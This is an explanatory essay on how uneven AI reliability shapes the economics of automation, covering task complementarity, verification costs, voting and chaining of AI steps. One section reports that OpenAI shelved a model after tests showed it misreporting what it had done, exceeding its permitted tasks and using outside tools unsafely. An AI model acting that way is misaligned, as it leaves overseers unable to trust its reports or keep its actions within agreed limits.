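In Gans's model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points, which fall at random with an average density of λ. Between two known points, a and b, it draws a straight line. Its expected squared error on a task at x is

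σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Using the AI gives a payoff of 1 − σ²(x)/q, and not using it gives zero. The number q is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when mistakes are expensive or hard to check.

Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between two and eight metres long. The longer spans sag more. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, the average gap between known points is 1/λ, but the gap that contains a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Users therefore face an average squared error of 1/(3λ), twice what a test would find if it gave every gap equal weight.

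A user who cannot tell which tasks the AI does well has to use it for everything or for nothing. Gans shows that using it for everything is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A "calibrated" user, who can see σ²(x) for each task, uses the AI only where the error is tolerable and always gains something. At the point where the uninformed user breaks even, Gans's formulas imply that the calibrated user would delegate about 60% of tasks and get about a third of the value of a flawless tool. Knowing where the AI is unreliable can therefore make it worth using even if the model doesn't improve.

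In this framework, models stay uneven as they improve. Doubling λ halves the average error, but the longest gaps remain just as long relative to the average one. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist as test scores rise. Those failures do less harm as λ rises, however. If it reaches ten times the break-even level, even the uninformed user gets 90% of the value of a flawless tool. This is compatible with Pueyo's view that growing ability will make the gaps unimportant, at least where errors do little harm. The framework also implies that developers can gain most by filling the longest gaps, which a test that weights all gaps equally would not reward.

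Users have to discover by trial and error which tasks AI does reliably. Gans shows that even users who experiment systematically learn this slowly when tasks differ in many ways, and faster in a narrow workflow with stable templates. Users can also fall into an "abstention trap". For example, a lawyer who stopped using AI for contracts after a bad experience gets no evidence that a new model has become good at them, and so doesn't benefit from the improvement until someone tries it.

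The model is theoretical, and its numbers depend on its assumptions. The doubling of experienced error comes from random spacing, and would disappear if the AI's knowledge were evenly spaced. The abstention trap depends on the assumption that a new version is never worse than the old one at any task. If an update does make the tool worse at some tasks, it can be dangerous for users to rely on what they had learned about where it works.

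### Consistency over repeated runs

Learning where a model works is also harder if its result changes from one attempt to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The Princeton group, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

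The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general assistance tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further tests, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time.

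Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. An agent that always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest therefore scores 1, while an equally accurate agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task scores 0.36.

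Rabanser and colleagues found that this kind of consistency was low in all 15 models, and that the newest ones had not reliably improved on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months, but overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

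Most models handled tool failures well, but many still performed differently depending on how an instruction was worded. A firm might test an agent on "cancel my subscription" and then find that it mishandles a customer who writes "end my plan".

The confidence results are relevant to Gans's calibrated user. The researchers asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. In recent models, average confidence matched average success much better than before. But a firm that wants to send only the doubtful cases to a person needs agents to be more confident when they have succeeded than when they have failed. Agents had generally improved at this on τ-bench, but on GAIA they had barely improved, and some of the newest models were worse.

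These findings come from two sets of tasks, each tested with one software setup, so other setups might do better. Five attempts are also too few to show whether an agent is reliable enough for long workflows. An agent that is right 95% of the time will pass all five attempts 77% of the time. METR's repeated runs suggest that consistency can improve quickly on particular tasks. On four AI research tasks where Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. However, METR picked tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered, so they had more room for improvement than most.

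A firm needs less reliability when a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely use imperfect coding assistants because a person reviews the code. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Rare failures that stop a release

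Success rates count all failures equally, but a few failures can cost more than all the successes save. Suppose an agent saves a firm £20 on each task, and once in 10,000 tasks it does something that costs £500,000. Those errors cost an average of £50 per task, more than the agent saves, so the firm would be better off without it even though it works 99.99% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the rare disasters. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers regard even rare ones as a critical obstacle to high-stakes use.

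In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model was meant to do complex work with less human help in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the decision came after the model, in tests, did not always disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

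The press accounts give no failure rates. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says only that the model "occasionally" went ahead without permission. But the problem evidently outweighed progress elsewhere. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. In some cases, the model also used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

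Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up easily leaves work for people to finish, but a persistent one may work around a restriction that was there for a reason. Training that makes a model finish more workflows could therefore make its rare failures more serious. Those failures are also harder to find when the agent misreports its work, because a reviewer who relies on its account will not know which steps to check.

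The decision delayed one model. OpenAI plans to investigate why the new version was worse in these respects and to keep refining the underlying model. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

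## When one weak task limits the whole output

An unreliable step does less harm the more the other steps can make up for it. If a model writes a poor description for one of a shop's hundred products, the shop loses some sales of that product, but if it gets one figure wrong in a tax return, the whole return is wrong.

Economists describe this difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm that minimises its costs will increase its relative use of the cheaper task by about σ%.

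If a company can answer customers' questions equally well by phone or email, it will use only the cheaper one, and σ is infinite. At the other extreme, a car needs four wheels and one body, so extra wheels are useless without more bodies, and σ is zero. A firm that always spends half its marketing budget on advertising and half on sales visits, whatever each costs, behaves as if σ were one. Annual accounts probably fall between zero and one, because a well-documented draft saves the reviewer some time, but more drafting can't replace the review.

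### How high the ceiling is

Consider an economy with many equally important tasks, where people do all of them at first. The standard formula for its output is

Y = [average of xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where xᵢ is the amount of task i. If every xᵢ starts at 1, output also starts at 1. AI then takes over a share a of the tasks and does them in unlimited quantity. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero as their quantity grows. Only the remaining share, 1−a, still counts:

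Y = [(1−a) · x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = x · (1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here x is the amount of each remaining task. If nobody joins the people who already do those tasks, x stays at 1 and output rises by a factor of (1−a)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the same labour is spread over fewer tasks, so x rises to 1/(1−a) and output rises by a factor of (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

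| σ | Half of tasks automated, nobody moves | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, nobody moves | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The ceiling on output is finite whenever σ is below one, but it can still be very high. Moving workers from automated tasks to the remaining ones can matter as much as σ. With 90% of tasks automated, either moving the workers or raising σ from near zero to 0.5 multiplies output by ten.

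The top row applies to the accounts that still need a four-hour review. The tenfold gain is possible only if the people who used to prepare the accounts can also review them. If only the existing reviewers are qualified, the number of finished accounts doesn't rise.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the more favourable case in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is only one possibility. Lawyers whose work is 90% automated might have less to do, and firms would then need fewer of them.

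*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, compares two extremes of how easily workers can change tasks. In one version, all labour can move immediately to the shrinking set of tasks that AI cannot do. In the other, nobody moves, and the bottlenecks are as strong as possible. Real workers are somewhere in between, since a bookkeeper can learn to review accounts but cannot become a surgeon within a year. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that very few models allow for such limited flexibility among the tasks within a job.

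If AI automates only a small part of the economy, it can raise GDP only a little. The MIT economist David Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who use the formula for the case where nobody moves to other work. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If the programmers could move to other work, the gain would be about 4% by the other formula.

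The ceilings also assume that AI can do an unlimited amount of each task it takes over. If 90% of tasks are automated, σ is 0.5 and no workers move to the remaining tasks, an AI that does ten times as much of each automated task as people did would raise output 5.3-fold, more than half of the possible tenfold gain. If the workers do move, the same AI would raise output tenfold, but the ceiling is a hundredfold, so getting close to it would take much more AI.

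### Kremer's O-ring model

The formula above covers how much of each task gets done, but a task can also fail because someone does it badly. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives it. The product's quality is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

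If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.99, the product is worth 0.90 of its full value. If one of them falls to 0.5, the product is worth 0.46, even though the average quality of the tasks is still 0.94. Making the other nine tasks perfect would raise the product's value only to 0.50, while raising the weak task from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it to 0.55. Because no task's quality can exceed 1, the product's value can never exceed the quality of its worst task.

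The same multiplication makes improving one task more valuable when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's score by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the product if the other nine are at 0.9, but 0.09 if they are at 0.99. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes Autor, who applies this point to automation, saying that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

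It is less clear how much of the economy works this way. On their podcast, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin conclude that Kremer's paper fits individual workers much better than whole economies. They informally guess that it is about 80% relevant to individuals and 20 to 30% relevant to the economy, and their reasoning is sound. A clever, strong worker who is lazy is still a bad worker, but an economy can often find another way to make a product. Benzell gives the example of the space shuttle, whose weakest part mattered a great deal when it was the only way to reach orbit. There are now several kinds of rocket with different weak parts. Substitution also tends to get easier with time, so a task that limits output this year may not do so in ten years.

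### What workers do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model to cover what happens to a worker's other tasks when a machine takes one over. It assumes the worker has a fixed amount of time, so a worker with fewer tasks can spend longer on each and do it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's blog, models a job as n tasks whose qualities multiply to give its output. The worker has h hours, and the quality of each task is b times the hours spent on it. A machine can do any task at a fixed quality θ for a rent r. Unlike in Kremer's model, quality has no upper limit.

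It is best for the worker to divide the time equally, so output without machines is (bh/n)ⁿ. If machines take over k tasks, output becomes

θᵏ × (bh/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The worker's original quality, q₀, is bh/n. Output rises if θ exceeds q₀(1−k/n)^((n−k)/k). With ten tasks and one machine, this threshold is 39% of q₀. It is this low because the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine tasks, and nine 11% improvements multiply to a factor of 2.58, which can outweigh much lower quality on the tenth.

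The table shows what happens in a ten-task job when the machines are 70% as good as the worker originally was and each machine rents for the value of the worker's original output.

| Tasks automated | Output | Rent | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 3 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 5.15 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 4.60 | 6 | −1.40 |

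Gans and Goldfarb first show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In the table, the first machine adds 0.81 to output and the second adds 1.11, because the second frees time in a job that is already more productive. The sixth machine reduces output. By then the worker spends twice the original time on each remaining task and does it twice as well, so handing one to a machine at 70% greatly lowers the quality of that task. A firm therefore can't decide whether to automate a task by comparing the machine with the worker on that task alone.

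They also find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles. The firm in the table would be worse off with one or two machines than with none, but better off with three. If the machines were 69% as good as the worker instead of 70%, even three would leave the firm slightly worse off, and it would automate nothing. If they then improved by one point, it would automate three tasks at once. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that the technology is not improving.

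The order of the steps can produce bundles too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model workflows in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one block. If AI can do six of twelve steps and they are consecutive, a person can hand over the work once and take it back once, but if they alternate with human steps, the work changes hands after every step. Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to carry out a step when it also carried out the neighbouring ones. This fits their model, but it could also be because neighbouring steps are similar kinds of work.

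The third result is that labour income can rise when AI automates part of a job. With three machines, the firm in the table has 16% more left to divide between itself and the worker, and it still cannot produce anything without the worker. An extra hour of work is also worth more. Originally, 1% more hours raised output by about 10%, a gain of 0.10. With three machines, it raises output by only about 7%, but output is four times as large, so the gain is 0.29.

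The size of these gains depends heavily on the assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality. Workers in general may also not share in them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that automation targets the tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, which makes their wage losses larger. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), better machines raise the productivity of labour but also crowd workers into fewer tasks. When tasks are sufficiently complementary, these two effects on wages cancel exactly in the long run, so wages stagnate.

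### What exposure scores leave out

Many forecasts of job losses begin with an exposure score, usually the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or speed up. The best-known study, "GPTs are GPTs" (2023) by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, counted a task as directly exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time it takes. It estimated that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks done by about 19%.

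The study made clear that these figures describe where people could use AI, but readers often take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of the job will disappear. The essay on Imas's blog describes how readers made this mistake with Andrej Karpathy's ranking of occupations by exposure, which spread widely online. Karpathy then explained that a language model had scored each job by how digital it was, and that he had never meant the scores as a serious forecast of which occupations would shrink.

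Gans and Goldfarb argue that adding up exposure task by task overstates displacement when tasks depend on one another. If a firm automates three of the ten tasks in a job, each worker can put the same total hours into the other seven and produce much more. The job's exposure score is 30%, but that is not a forecast that the firm will need 30% less labour.

Whether the firm then keeps all its workers depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which is measured by the elasticity of demand. If output per worker doubles and the price halves, sales have to double to keep everyone employed. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales would rise to 2.8 times their original level and the firm would need 41% more workers. At 0.5, sales would rise by only 41% and it would need 29% fewer. With the fourfold gain in the table and an elasticity of 0.5, about half of the workers would lose their jobs.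 That is more than the exposure score suggests, so exposure scores can understate displacement as well as overstate it.

Demand for labour also depends on how AI exposure is distributed across the tasks in a job. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier evidence that higher average exposure reduces this demand, while exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it because workers shift to their other tasks. The focus mechanism would predict this effect of concentration, but average exposure is still informative.

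Drawing on work by Autor and Neil Thompson, Gans adds that the effect on wages and employment depends on whether AI takes the easy tasks or the hard ones. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is handling exceptions and solving problems. Fewer people can do it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people qualify for what is left, and employment can rise while wages fall. Two jobs with the same exposure score could therefore have opposite changes in wages and employment.

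### Which tasks are essential

In these models, output requires every task, but a list of what workers do may include tasks that the product doesn't need. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) points out that such a list does not explain why the tasks form one job. For example, an accountant needs receipts, but someone else could chase the missing ones. She may do it herself because she already knows which ones are missing, and a colleague would have to work that out again.

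We can test whether a task is essential by asking what would happen if nobody did it. If nobody made the year-end adjustments to a company's accounts, the profit figure would be wrong. If the directors did not approve the accounts, the figures would be just as accurate, but the company would be breaking the law. If nobody retyped the invoices into a second computer system, the accounts would be unaffected as long as the two systems could share data. Other tasks matter only later. A firm that stops training juniors can still finish this year's accounts, but in ten years it may have nobody to review them.

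*Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. An accountant who enters payments herself, for example, may notice an unusual one. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because workers no longer need the practice. This conflicts with the focus mechanism, in which giving up a task can only help workers do the others.

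A study of Polish endoscopists, cited in Autor's slides, suggests that losing practice can make doctors worse at their work. After four centres introduced AI to help find precancerous growths, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. The study covered the three months before and after the change and had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the drop.

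Task lists may also leave out something important. Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), knows of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suspects that most people would deny that their own job could be automated by automating a set of well-defined tasks, and that they think this is possible only for jobs they understand less well. If he is right, AI could do every task on the list and still be unable to do the whole job. But the number of radiologists could also be growing because demand for scans is rising or because rules require a doctor.

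Even a task that exists by custom can limit output for decades if other work depends on it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators who connected calls by hand were once more than half of the workforce. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Customers did not need a person to connect their calls, but nearly every other part of the business had developed around the manual switchboard, so AT&T had to adapt both the firm and the machines before they could work together.

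### When the last task goes

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker gains from automation only if there is still a task left to do. In the ten-task job, once machines do nine of the tasks, the worker spends all their time on the tenth and does it ten times as well as before. Automating that task too would reduce output unless the machine did it at least ten times as well as the worker originally did.

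If we measure machine quality θ in units of the worker's original quality, output is 10θ⁹ with the worker and θ¹⁰ without. The most the firm would pay to keep the worker is the difference, θ⁹(10−θ), plus the rent on a tenth machine. This amount rises until the machines are nine times as good as the worker originally was, then falls steeply. When they are ten times as good, the worker is worth only the rent on one machine. A commenter on Imas's blog similarly suggests that white-collar workers may become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

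These large multiples arise because the model puts no upper limit on quality. A lawyer might keep improving a legal strategy with more time, but a bookkeeper can't improve a bank reconciliation that is already correct. Once a worker does the last task perfectly, extra time adds nothing, and a machine only has to match that accuracy at a lower cost. Focusing on the last task therefore protects workers much less when that task has a right answer.

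Firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than any other. The essay on Imas's blog gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, the firm still has to employ the workers. If no other task needs a person, automating this one saves the firm their entire wages. Exposure scores therefore understate the risk to jobs with few tasks. A management consultant does seven or eight different kinds of work, but a long-haul lorry driver mainly drives. About three million Americans drive lorries for a living, and companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless lorries on some American routes.

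Autor's slides describe the same change for a whole economy. As long as people do some of the necessary tasks, the value of an extra worker grows at the same rate as output. Once machines can do every task, an extra worker adds only as much as the computing power needed to do the same work, and that contribution stays constant even if the economy grows exponentially. People could still work, but output would no longer depend on it. Wages could change before then, because an employer who can credibly threaten to automate the whole job has a stronger position in pay negotiations even while people still do the last task.

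## Redesigning work around what AI does badly

A task that AI does badly limits output only while the work depends on it. Firms can often change the work instead of waiting for a better model. This table lists the main ways to do so, with examples from preparing a company's accounts.

| Workaround | Example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the task to a person | An accountant decides which debts are doubtful | People know in advance which tasks AI will fail, and handing over the work is quick |
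| Check and repair | An accountant reviews AI's draft and corrects it | Checking takes much less time than doing the task |
| Repeat and vote | AI classifies an expense three times and the majority wins | Each attempt is usually right, and different attempts fail on different cases |
| Split into smaller steps | AI matches one payment at a time | Each step has a clear answer and needs little outside information |
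| Use another tool or method | A program adds up the ledger | A more reliable tool exists, and the model gives it the right inputs |
| Change the surroundings | Suppliers send electronic invoices, so nobody has to read paper ones | The firm has enough control over the surroundings, and the task is common enough to repay the cost |

When a person takes over a task that AI does badly, the handover can take longer than the task. An accountant who did all the work herself would already know the client's file, but if AI did the rest of the work, she might have to read the file for 20 minutes before making a five-minute decision.

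### When checking pays

Suppose a worker tries AI first, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is wrong. Let r be the cost of running the AI, c the cost of checking, p the AI's success rate and h the cost of doing the task by hand, all measured in minutes of work. The expected cost is r + c + (1 − p)h, so using AI pays if

r + c < p × h

If a task takes a person 60 minutes, using an AI that takes 5 minutes to run and 10 to check, and succeeds 80% of the time, brings the expected time to 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 minutes. The 12 minutes come from the 20% chance that the person has to do the task anyway. If checking takes 40 minutes and the AI succeeds half the time, the expected time is 5 + 40 + 30 = 75 minutes, and the worker would be faster without it. Making this second AI perfect would reduce that to 45 minutes, and so would cutting the check to 10 minutes, even if the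 AI still failed half the time.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to professional tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI said when it announced the test that the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But *GDPval* puts the speed-up from GPT-5 at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert has reviewed the output and redone what failed, as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*. A review took 109 minutes on average, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes an expert needed to do the task. Lijo calculates that this would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never failed. Newer models fail less often, but they can exceed that limit only if reviews become shorter.

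The formula assumes that the check finds every failure. Lijo also models checks that can miss mistakes. If a draft contains a mistake, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the draft's chance of containing a mistake exceeds

κ / (D − R)

where R is the time needed to repair a mistake and D is the time it costs later if nobody finds it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and D is 10 hours, so the threshold is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, the best check lasts about 12 minutes. If 1% do, it lasts less than a minute.

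In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake, because the worker spends less time checking the better model's drafts. Improving the model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the model is so good that checking stops being worthwhile. To show with 95% confidence that a model has reached that point, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes. Because AI is jagged, finding no mistakes in one kind of draft would be weak evidence about another kind.

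Workers who trust a model too much can look productive. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks mistakes are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses the firm 33.5 minutes overall, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment used one model as the reviewer, so it does not show how people would behave.

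*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the need to verify AI's work will limit the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating work keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and on how long results take to appear. AI can therefore do more and more work that people cannot afford to check. Firms may still use this work, because they receive the savings while others bear some of the harm.

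The simple cost formula supports part of this argument. As AI becomes nearly free and nearly perfect, r and (1 − p)h approach zero and only c remains. But c need not keep depending on human time, since computers can check bank reconciliations, program code and formal proofs. Catalini and colleagues' argument is stronger for work such as business strategy, where a bad decision may not show for years. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots. This problem also affects voting.

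### Repeating and voting

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If it makes three independent attempts at each question, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority answer is therefore right 97.2% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 35% of the time, so taking the majority answer makes the result worse.

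The gain depends on the attempts failing on different questions. If all three fail on the same 10% of questions, the majority fails on them too and accuracy stays at 90%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the cases in between by letting each voter's success depend partly on a factor that all voters share. If this factor accounts for half the variation and each voter is right 90% of the time, the paper's formula implies that even an unlimited number of voters would reach only 96.5% accuracy, slightly less than three independent voters would.

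*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a related formula for how much the share of correct votes varies. When the correlation between voters' successes is 0.25, this share varies about as much with a thousand voters as with four independent ones.

Having different models vote on an answer can make their errors more independent, but it may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, and that more accurate models also share more errors.

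Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors were only part of the problem, since the vote also included models with accuracy as low as 57.7%. But a firm that treated agreement as proof would have accepted many wrong answers.

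Voting is also harder when a task has no single correct answer. Three sets of advice for a client, which may each be partly right, are harder to compare than three attempts at classifying an expense.

### Splitting a task into a million steps

Splitting a task can replace one answer that is hard to compare with many that are easy to compare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

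Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the new position. MAKER sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even then.

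If each answer is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the chance of completing s steps without an error as

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With 99.9% accuracy per answer and no voting, the model would on average make its first error after about a thousand moves. With a three-vote lead at the same accuracy, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing all of the roughly one million moves. At 99% accuracy, increasing the lead from three votes to four raises that chance from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can stay practical even for extremely long tasks.

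The formula assumes that errors are independent, and in the experiment they nearly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. But some moves were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers put a complete strategy in the prompt, so the model didn't have to plan. The steps were nearly identical, a few numbers described everything the model needed to know, and each step had one correct answer. Because the researchers knew those answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the size of the lead before the full run.

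Most professional work lacks some of these advantages. In Surge AI's tax assignments, for example, nobody can give the model a fixed list of steps in advance. If the model overlooks a document at the start, voting on later steps won't recover the missing information. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from finding one and leave finding plans mainly to future work, although they report promising early results in which models split up long multiplications themselves.

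The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether language models could carry out a long process, but a firm with this problem should just use the program. Similarly, a model that is bad at arithmetic can call a calculator, and one that does not know a law can look it up.

Tools do not fix every weakness. Without internet access, the models that Manrique and colleagues tested cited the correct legal rule only about half the time in written answers. Looking up the law should help, but American legal tools that did so still gave wrong answers 17 to 33% of the time, according to earlier work cited by Manrique and colleagues. A model can retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one.

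### Why the position of a weak step matters

Checking after every small step can take more time than AI saves. In the blocks of neighbouring AI steps that Demirer and colleagues study, which they call chains, a person checks only the final result. If the check fails, the worker runs the chain again. When managing and checking one attempt takes t minutes and the steps have success rates q₁, q₂ and so on, the average cost of the chain is

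t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Suppose AI succeeds 95% of the time at gathering a client's records, 80% at judging which debts are doubtful, and 95% at drafting the accounts. Managing and checking an attempt takes 10 minutes, whether it covers one step or all three. An accountant can judge the debts in 8 minutes but needs an hour for each of the other steps.

The firm saves time by giving AI the judgement step, even though the accountant does that step faster herself. It takes her 8 minutes, whereas AI would need 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes of her time. But if she does it, she has to check the AI steps before and after it separately, and the total is 10.5 + 8 + 10.5 = 29 minutes. If AI does all three steps as one chain, she can check them together, and the total is 10/(0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 14 minutes.

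Now suppose AI judges the debts correctly only 30% of the time. The full chain would take 37 minutes, so the accountant should make the judgement after all, for a total of 29. But the firm could also have AI gather the records and draft the accounts with the doubtful debts left blank, and have the accountant fill them in at the end. AI's two steps would then form a chain that takes 11 minutes, and the total would fall to 19. Moving the weak step saves the firm about a third of the time, even though AI is no better at it.

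These savings are possible only if a final check can reveal mistakes made anywhere in the chain and takes no longer as the chain grows. This is doubtful for accounts, because a poor judgement about a debt may not show in the draft.

Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps, one of which is much harder for AI. They measure AI quality as the chance of completing a task of standard difficulty. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, labour costs fall from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, AI is good enough at the harder step to make chaining both worthwhile, and costs fall much further, to 2, as quality approaches 1.

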